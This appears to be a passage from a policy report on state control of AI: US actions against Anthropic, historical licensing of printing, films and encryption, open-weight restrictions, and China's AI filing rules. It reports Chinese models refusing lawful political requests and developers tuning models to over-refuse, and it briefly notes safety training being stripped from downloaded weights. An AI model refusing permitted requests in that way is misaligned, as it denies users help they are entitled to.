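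Both results can stand for now because the cases involve different laws. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from the military procurement covered by the second law, but it cannot stop a contractor from using Claude for its own unrelated work. However, the two courts disagree about whether officials punished Anthropic for its speech.

Neither ruling is final. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects them to agree, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three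 major cases since 2018.

In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not for forcing a uniform manufacturer to stop using Claude for its accounts. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed Lin's decision but noted that it left open whether a company's choices about how others use its technology are themselves protected speech.

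### De facto licensing

Under de facto licensing, no law requires official approval, but companies cannot safely release a product without it. Dean Ball, the critic of monitoring built into chips, had predicted de facto licensing when Trump signed the executive order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he argued that his prediction had come true. His main complaint was that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

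The Center for American Progress, which seldom agrees with Ball's side of politics, reached the same conclusion. It argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that displeased the government. OpenAI has not said that it felt threatened, but its managers very likely noticed that the official making the request had recently disabled a competitor's best product, which would make the request harder to refuse.

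In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute the day after the shutdown, Frazier (2026) argued that the Commerce letter violated each of several basic legal principles: people should be able to find out the rules that apply to them, and to do so before they act, and officials should use only powers they clearly have and treat like cases alike. As evidence of unequal treatment, he noted that other companies also offered models with advanced hacking abilities and that none was known to have received a letter.

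R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer's warning that unexplained export controls will make companies "slow-walk new models". The GPT-5.6 preview gives this prediction some support, although the delay was only 12 days.

Axios reported that the letter made some foreign governments doubt whether they could depend on American AI. Lawfare published a related complaint that such controls bar developers' own foreign engineers from the models they build. The second letter dealt with that problem for Anthropic's staff, but only after two weeks.

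Many people wanted the government involved before release. Altman endorsed the executive order, and OpenAI said it would press for compulsory testing of advanced systems, arguing that no company should decide alone. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" suggests that the motive may be self-interest, because the largest companies have the best access to officials and can help write rules that keep smaller rivals out. It notes that one law firm was already advising clients to position themselves for "trusted-partner designation". However, Altman's irritation over GPT-5.6 suggests that the arrangement does not always suit companies with that access.

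Amodei had gone further than Altman. In an essay published a few days before the shutdown, he said the government should have the power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Gyges (2026) quotes the essay in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* and concludes that Anthropic "directly asked for this to happen". That conclusion is overstated, because Amodei wanted the power to cover four specified risks and to depend on a third-party assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". As far as outsiders can tell, the June letter met none of these conditions.

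The Center for American Progress also thinks a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. So the main disagreement is more about who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can object than about whether the government should ever be able to stop a release.

### The five questions applied

| | Executive order and framework | Commerce letter of 12 June | Pentagon designations |
|---|---|---|---|
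| Scope | Models above a secret level of hacking ability | Two models and all foreign nationals, in practice every user | One company and, at their widest, all its dealings with military contractors |
| Discretion | The NSA director designates models, and nothing defines a trusted partner | Officials decide on each licence, with no published standard | The defence secretary judges the risk |
| Secrecy | The benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished | The government withheld the letter and gave the company only verbal evidence | Officials announced the ban publicly, and their reasons came out in court |
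| Court review | The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce | One customer sued | Two courts reached opposite conclusions |
| Reversibility | A president can revoke the order | The government lifted the controls after 18 days | A judge set one aside, and the other remains |

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it, and might teach attackers something. But the rules for choosing trusted partners could be published without revealing anything about how a model breaks into a network. Keeping them secret mainly protects officials from having to explain why one company got access and another didn't.

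The Commerce letter scores worst on scope because, although it was aimed at foreigners, it had more spillover than any other control described so far. A developer that fears another such letter now has a reason to record every customer's nationality in advance.

The letter was easy to reverse, which limited the damage, but its influence on companies has lasted longer. Anthropic's commitments to the government remained in place after the controls expired, and a later administration could send another letter on the same legal theory unless a court or Congress rejects that theory.

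### Abuse shown and abuse made possible

The best evidence of political use comes from the Pentagon dispute. The threat, the president's insults and the ban on unrelated business are on record, and a judge found that they amounted to unlawful retaliation. Two appeals judges found no violation in the same dispute, so the first ruling may not last. Even if they are right, the government penalised a domestic company with a label meant for saboteurs after it refused a contract term.

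The evidence that the June letter was politically motivated is much weaker. Commerce did single out a company that another department was fighting in court. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which is consistent with either punishment for defiance or concern about security. But the warning came from Amazon, the model's hacking ability was real, and officials restored access once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. They also held back OpenAI's model, though less forcefully. Anthropic itself called the letter a misunderstanding, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The procedure was arbitrary and seriously harmed ordinary users, but the evidence does not establish a political motive.

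The Center for American Progress describes other possible abuses but offers no evidence that any has happened. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Officials could delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's output about politics.

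Outsiders would find it hard to tell if the government had shown favouritism in deciding who may use a model. Several senators have written to the administration asking for details of the approval framework. Publishing a list of trusted partners and the reasons for each refusal would let people check for favouritism without disclosing anything useful to a hacker.

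## Licences to publish code, model weights and research

A government can approve a model's customers only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because once people can download the weights, nobody has a list of customers. To control a downloadable model, a government has to require a licence before anyone publishes it. Governments have tried this with books, films, encryption software and nuclear physics.

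Instead of requiring a licence, a government could let people publish and prosecute them afterwards. Prosecutors then have to prove a case in open court, and meanwhile the public can read the work and judge whether the prosecution is fair. Under licensing, officials can suppress a work just by delaying a decision, and if they refuse a licence, few people ever learn what the work contained. American courts therefore presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, even where the state could lawfully punish the same publication later. But punishment after publication can't undo the harm, which matters more for a working weapon design than for an insult to a minister.

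### England's Licensing Act of 1662

In 1662 Parliament passed *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, usually called the Licensing Act. With few exceptions, printers had to get a licence for each book and enter it in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London book trade's guild. The Lord Chancellor or senior judges licensed law books, a secretary of state licensed history and politics, and the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry. The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London licensed almost everything else, including science and philosophy, although the universities could license books printed within their own limits. The licenser kept a copy so that the printer couldn't quietly change the text.

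Parliament controlled the equipment too. It planned to cut the trade to 20 master printers, besides the king's and the universities' printers, and most of them could keep only two presses. Each master printer had to post a bond of £300 against printing anything unlicensed. Carpenters and smiths had to notify the Stationers' Company before they made a press or its ironwork.

Royal messengers or the company's officers could search printers' and booksellers' premises at any hour to find secret presses. They needed a special warrant from the king or a secretary of state to search homes outside the trade. They could seize unlicensed sheets and take the offenders to a magistrate, who had to jail them until trial. A first conviction brought a three-year ban from the trade, and a second brought a lifetime ban plus any punishment short of death or maiming. Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of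 the Press in 1663, raided the printer John Twyn that year and caught him working on a book that justified rebellion. The state executed Twyn for treason, a much older crime than unlicensed printing.

The Act had a two-year term. Parliament renewed it until 1679, let it lapse, and revived it in 1685. In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it and gave the Lords 18 reasons, several of which would apply to a badly drafted AI licence. The Act set no limit on licensers' fees and no deadline for inspecting imported books, so a shipment could rot at the customs house while its owner went bankrupt. It banned "offensive" books without defining them, so the word's meaning could change with the monarch. MPs noted that if the Catholic James II were still king, books against Catholicism might count as offensive. A smith could break the Act without knowing that the iron he forged was for a printing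 press. The Act had also failed to stop seditious books.

Trade had more to do with this than principle did. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, finds clear parallels between the list and the views of the philosopher John Locke, a friend of the MP who presented it. Both were mainly complaints about the Stationers' monopoly and its expensive, badly printed editions of the classics. But Locke also argued for punishment after publication. Free Speech History's *1695* quotes his view that a man should have "liberty to print whatever he would speak" and answer for it if he broke the law.

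Governments often used that alternative. An essay published by Gale describes how Richard Francklin was convicted in 1731 for printing criticism of a treaty, and how the government pursued the MP John Wilkes in 1763 for an article attacking the peace that ended the Seven Years' War. Printing was still not safe after licensing ended, but people could read Wilkes's article before the government acted against him.

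### The Freedman tests

American law still permits some licensing, on conditions that come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that they would have approved the film, but it convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction because the licensing procedure lacked three safeguards:

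1. The burden of proof must fall on the censor, who has to show that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. Until a judge rules, any ban can only preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as possible.
3. The court must decide promptly. Only a judge who has heard both sides can impose a final ban.

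The justices expected a censor to be less sensitive to free expression than a court, since "the censor's business is to censor". Maryland's record supported this view, because the state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. But in the one case with known timings, the first court ruling took four months and final victory six. Few cinema owners would fight that long over one film, so a wrong decision by the board could easily become final.

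The Court did not specify a number of days. It pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. Under that law, a judge held a hearing within a day after both sides had stated their cases and ruled within two days after the hearing ended. Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court (1968) rejected Chicago's film licensing system, in which the administrative stage alone took 50 to 57 days.

### Encryption as a munition

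Until the mid-1990s, American export law put strong encryption on the same list as weapons. Anyone sending encryption software abroad needed a licence, and posting it on the internet could count as sending it abroad.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread overseas. Customs investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and he faced the threat of prison throughout. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on the question. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code, the version people can read, as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

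Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. It found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. It also found that they failed the *Freedman* tests, because there was no deadline for deciding applications referred to the president and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

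That September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government changed the rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told officials where it was. Software companies had been lobbying for years against limits that their foreign competitors didn't face, so Bernstein's lawsuit was at most one cause of the change.

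Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials had said he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but not the same code in electronic form. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

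| Licensing system | Time limit | Court review | Who had to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| English books, 1662 | None | The Act provided none | The author or printer |
| Maryland films, before 1965 | None | Four to six months in one reported case | The cinema owner |
| Encryption code, late 1990s | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | None | The applicant |
| New York's law on obscene books | A hearing within a day, a ruling within two days after it | No ban until a judge had ruled | The state |

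### What the courts settled about code

These cases settled less than people often claim. Two appeals courts treated source code as speech, but one withdrew its opinion and the other never decided whether the licensing rules were lawful. The Supreme Court heard neither case. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly left open whether object code, the form that a machine runs, is protected, though Mark and Scher (2025) wrongly say in *Governing AI R&D* that the court denied it protection. The question matters because object code is the closest precedent for model weights.

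Code can be regulated even when it counts as speech. The judges in *Junger* said courts should also consider what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but still upheld an order barring a hackers' magazine from posting it.

### Nuclear secrets and AI research

Nuclear secrecy began as a voluntary practice among scientists. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues started withholding their own papers so that Nazi Germany could not use them. One withheld result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher cite, German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The Atomic Energy Act later made secrecy compulsory. It covers information about nuclear weapons from the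 moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen working from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Only one court has directly considered this doctrine, in 1979. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, reasoning that the right to life came before the right to publish and that a mistake could be irreversible. The ban held for six months, until a newspaper in Madison printed another writer's letter containing much the same information. The government then dropped its case, the magazine ran the article, and no higher court ever ruled on the judge's order.

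*The Progressive* shows that an American judge will sometimes block publication, and that the order may achieve little once several people can work out the secret. No state is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article, but the article alone was never enough, because building one also takes rare materials and a large industry.

Mark and Scher write that a law classifying AI research in a similar way would be a "classic" prior restraint, the kind that courts are least willing to allow. Under a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 the government could point to real bombs, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

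The AI break-ins of 2026 have slightly strengthened the government's case. But they are evidence about finished models, and a research paper might only describe a cheaper way to train one. Someone would have to spend months and a lot of money before the idea could hurt anyone, so a judge might not consider the harm "immediate".

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, and the paper calls classification a sound policy. This makes the paper's claim that the courts would be a serious obstacle more convincing.

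The ban also faces practical objections. Szilard needed the cooperation of a fairly small circle of physicists, whereas AI researchers work in universities and companies all over the world. An American professor could go to prison for publishing an idea that a laboratory in Beijing posts the following month. A treaty could in theory extend the ban to both countries. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find faults in the methods developers use to keep models safe. Companies can already keep their own discoveries secret, as Szilard did, without any new official power.

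### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher judge that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write them in a readable language, teach them in graduate courses and argue over them. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one and because weights are instructions to a machine, much like object code. Rozenshtein (2024) makes the same distinction between weights and source code in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sharing dangerous weights targets what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

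The analogy with object code isn't conclusive. Nobody can read the data on a film disc either, yet a state could hardly escape *Freedman* by licensing the disc instead of the film. The best reply is that a disc plays the same film every time, while a model produces what its user asks for, including working attack code. But much of what people ask for is plainly speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that letting the government decide what a model may produce would be worse than protecting it. Mark and Scher largely agree about output when a person is using the model to express something.

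Even if model weights are speech, a release licence could survive in court if the law included the *Freedman* safeguards and set clear standards for approval. A rule based on what a model can do, such as breaking into networks, might face only a moderately strict test. Checking for bioweapon instructions might face a stricter test because it involves looking at text, and the government might have to show a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could pass even the stricter test, citing a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training, even in peaceful conflict resolution. Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic, concluding in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

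### A licence with safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. This seems right. The protections would help the law survive in court. The *Freedman* tests also guard against long delays, refusals that officials don't have to justify, and decisions that no court promptly reviews, which would be problems in a licence for weights even if weights were not speech.

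An agency might, for instance, get 30 days to test a model. By the end, it would have to approve the release or ask a judge to stop it, showing what the model could do that already available ones couldn't. The judge could review classified test results in private with help from an independent expert. The administration's voluntary framework falls well short of this. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers because the government hasn't published it.

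In one respect, the government has a stronger case for holding back model weights than films, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. If a court wrongly holds back a film, the audience can see it later, and if it wrongly lets one through, the damage is usually small. This difference justifies keeping a model private while a judge considers it, which *Freedman* allows for a short fixed period, but it doesn't justify leaving the licence application undecided.

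Delays also do more harm in AI than they did in film. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A delay as long as Chicago's 57-day film procedure would have lengthened that gap by nearly two-thirds. A developer who expected such a wait might well publish from another country, just as film distributors could skip the few states that had censors.

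### How open-weight models push controls towards users

The same three-month gap makes it hard to control AI through a handful of American companies. If the government orders one of them to keep a dangerous ability behind its safeguards, people may be able to download a foreign model with a similar ability a few months later. The gap is an average across general tests and could be longer for a particular dangerous ability. Once such a model is available, a government that still wanted to keep the ability from the public would have to act against copies of the model. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be enforced. The answer depends on how close to individual users officials are willing to enforce it.

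| Where officials act | What they would do | How people could avoid it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require approval before release | Use a model published abroad | A few companies |
| Hosting site | Order the site to remove the files | Use copies on other sites or file-sharing networks | Everyone who downloads models |
| Cloud company | Forbid customers to run listed models | Use their own machines or a foreign cloud | Businesses, universities and start-ups |
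| Internet provider | Block downloads | Use an encrypted connection or a portable drive | Potentially every internet user |
| Owner of the computer | Make it a crime to keep the files | Hide them | Anyone whose device the police search |

In 1662 the English Parliament imposed a similar series of controls on authors, printers, importers, blacksmiths and finally private houses, each making up for the failure of the one before.

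Controls on hosting and cloud companies would affect the strongest models most, because these are too big for home computers. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes and need four H200 chips to hold them in memory. Most users would have to rent that hardware. A 10-billion-parameter model takes up only about 5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film, and runs on an ordinary laptop. Hosting sites can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, but even slight retraining changes the hash. Officials would then have to test unfamiliar files or ban whole categories of them.

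At least one American politician has already proposed extending controls to users. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, with prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations. Its wording was broad enough that downloading a Chinese model might have counted as importing it. The bill has not become law. If weights are speech, *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 decision that Mark and Scher cite on the rights of listeners, would also be an obstacle to such a law. In that case the Supreme Court held that the post office could not require Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before it was delivered.

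The government can also slow foreign developers without restricting downloads. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that in the summer's dispute over Chinese models, American trade measures addressed fraudulent access to models and chip smuggling, not the publication of weights. Such measures could widen the three-month gap, but they would not affect models already in circulation.

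### The security case and its costs

The security case for limits on open weights is strong. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attacks, close accounts, repair a faulty safeguard or shut the model down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and a user may be able to remove the copy's safety training cheaply, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat. An attacker would then have roughly the kind of model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested with the safeguards off.

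Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that all developers should have to reduce their models' risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they publish the weights. It concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents so far involved closed models. Although the standard would be the same for everyone, open-weight developers can't meet it by monitoring users. They have to build safeguards into the weights or leave dangerous knowledge out of them. A rule that required monitoring would therefore in effect ban open weights.

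In July 2026, American officials were considering limits on open-weight and Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies opposed a blanket ban and asked regulators to concentrate on specific risks. Techdirt, in the full title of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), charged that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from strict conditions on open ones. Nvidia gains when more organisations buy chips to run models themselves. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because, he argues, they discourage investment in frontier models. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that argument, which concerns the pace of progress rather than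 safety.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter on Nvidia's website, describes what the public would lose. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. They can also inspect and change it. For some users, privacy matters more than cost. A person who runs a model at home leaves no conversations on a company's servers, needs no identity check, and can't lose access because of a letter from the Commerce Department. A dissident has good reason to prefer a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off, but Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* exaggerates when it calls such models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, since activists managed without them until a few years ago.

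Stopping a release helps most when the model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can do yet. Even a few months' delay would then give software companies time to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. After that, similar weights will probably be available elsewhere, and a continuing ban would mostly affect people who obey it. A short hold on publication, reviewed by a judge, is therefore much better suited to this case than a permanent power over what people download.

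## China's AI filing rules as a control on speech

China's government reviews AI services before the public can use them, and no independent court supervises the review. A company that wants to launch a chatbot has to test it for privacy, copyright and discrimination problems, and the same tests cover content that officials regard as subversive. A chatbot therefore has to meet political requirements to pass the safety tests.

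### How a chatbot gets approval

The main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translation in AGORA), took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Universities and companies that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt.

Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's list of 12 virtues, which includes patriotism and harmony as well as democracy and freedom. It also prohibits content such as incitement to subversion, obscenity, false information and anything "harming the nation's image". That last phrase could cover accurate criticism, much as "offensive" could in England's Licensing Act.

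A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a public chatbot could, goes through these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It tests the model's answers and carries out a security assessment.
3. It files details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
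4. It files the service itself through the CAC's local office.
5. After launch, it displays the model's name and filing number in the app.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's AI filing process as government approval before release. The rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days to process a complete application. The 2023 Measures set no deadline for reviewing the service and describe no way to appeal.

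The provider's duties continue after approval. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must act against the user, for example by suspending the account, keep the records and report it. Inciting subversion is a crime in China, so providers can be required to act against users for political dissent as well as for fraud.

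### What the technical standard measures

The pass marks come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and remains in force in 2026. The organisations that drafted it include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to the translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

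The standard defines 31 risks. It classes eight as violations of socialist core values, ranging from subverting state power to pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information.

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items of each type checked by hand | 96% acceptable |
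| Keyword list for filtering | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None |
| Questions that test the model's answers | 2,000, updated monthly, with at least 1,000 used in a test | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 300 used in a test | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500, with at least 300 used in a test | No more than 5% refused |

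The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse all questions about China. The questions that the model should not refuse must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Since the answers must also be free of the 31 risks, a company's safest course is to train its model to give the official view.

Companies have to guess much of what officials want. The standard calls for a list of 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the company chooses the other 7,500.

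The pass marks are also looser than they look. Suppose a company includes only the minimum number of questions on separatism, and its model fails all of them but gets everything else right. The model would give 50 bad answers out of 2,000 (a 97.5% pass rate) and miss 20 refusals out of 500 (a 96% refusal rate), so it would pass both tests. But officials would hardly accept such a model. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. Those teams' judgement probably matters more than the published percentages.

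The standard is formally a recommendation, and most of its figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are releasing new models so quickly. But the standard's introduction describes it as a basis for filing and testing, so companies have good reason to follow it.

### How many services have filed

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 as of 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that run on models already filed.

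The procedure hasn't stopped companies from launching chatbots. But the notice counts only successful applications, so outsiders can't tell how many applicants failed, gave up or changed their models to pass.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused no more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Most of the models date from 2023, but DeepSeek's 2025 model still refused about 36% of the time.

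A newer experiment isolates the political element better. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four leading Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign country. In one case Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't do so for Chinese cities.

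The models were especially likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often leave criticism alone and concentrate on posts that could bring people together. The models followed a similar pattern, but they also refused many requests that only criticised the government. When asked to classify the requests, they could usually tell criticism from organising, so the refusals weren't simply the result of mixing up the two. One explanation is that developers make their models refuse too much because a forbidden answer could get them into more trouble than an unhelpful one. Liu and colleagues could not separate this from the effects of training data or of general safety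 training.

American models showed a weaker form of the pattern, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country. Chinese regulation can't directly explain their refusals. Developers may have worried about users' safety, or the models may have learned the caution from their training data.

A model can have a low overall refusal rate and still concentrate its refusals on particular subjects. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of English requests, fewer than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 3.9%, but its refusals clustered on subjects such as free speech in China. Counting refusals can also miss evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers, compared with 2% in English, avoided the request without openly refusing, often by sending the user to official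 channels.

### Downloaded models and hosted services

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Running one privately removes one layer of censorship and leaves another.

The outer layer is a filter on the company's servers. DeepSeek's official app monitors conversations and can cut off or overwrite an answer on a sensitive topic, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). These filters can be crude. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's service rejected routine questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company, because the company's annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping. Moonshot's own service for its Kimi model rejected 20 financial questions, including six about Nintendo, but the model answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through another company's service.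 Such failures made up only 0.08% of attempts in the final results, but DeepSeek's service would have been useless to an analyst who needed Moutai's accounts.

Direct political criticism triggers the filters much more often. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the newer Kimi K3 could answer. Ten of the 19 models in that test treated criticism of China much like any other political subject.

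The inner layer of censorship is in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model downloads the censorship too. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and other companies' models did not. R1 censored such prompts even when it ran on a private machine. In 97% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. Because the prompts were chosen for triggering censorship, the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it. They are consistent with a system that penalises models for refusing to answer questions about China as well as for criticising it.

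Censorship also varies with the language of the question. When CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI, but its finding that censorship was stronger in Chinese matches Pan and Xu's.

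Models that other developers derive from public weights don't always keep the original's censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose output denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model derived from it whose output acknowledged the camps. Chinese officials can still stop a company from offering the second model to the public in China, but they can't block a copy offered abroad.

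### What users experience

A Chinese user normally logs in with a telephone number, which the phone company has already linked to an identity document. Companies must verify users' identities under several rules, including the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and regulations on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023. The 2023 Measures contain no real-name clause, although a draft had one. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a similar requirement for websites, but no Chinese court is likely to do the same. The Measures forbid companies to collect unnecessary personal data or pass it on illegally, but this gives dissidents little protection because the law also requires companies to report illegal activity.

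Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. A picture or video carries a visible notice and hidden data that identify the company that generated it. The purpose is reasonable, since a label can help viewers recognise a fake. But like printer dots, the hidden data may also help trace a file to a person, through the company's records. Regulators acted in February 2026 against the spread of false information without AI labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

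People in China mostly can't use foreign chatbots. Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules, and several American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, don't serve China. People can get around the blocking with a virtual private network, but this takes effort and carries some legal risk.

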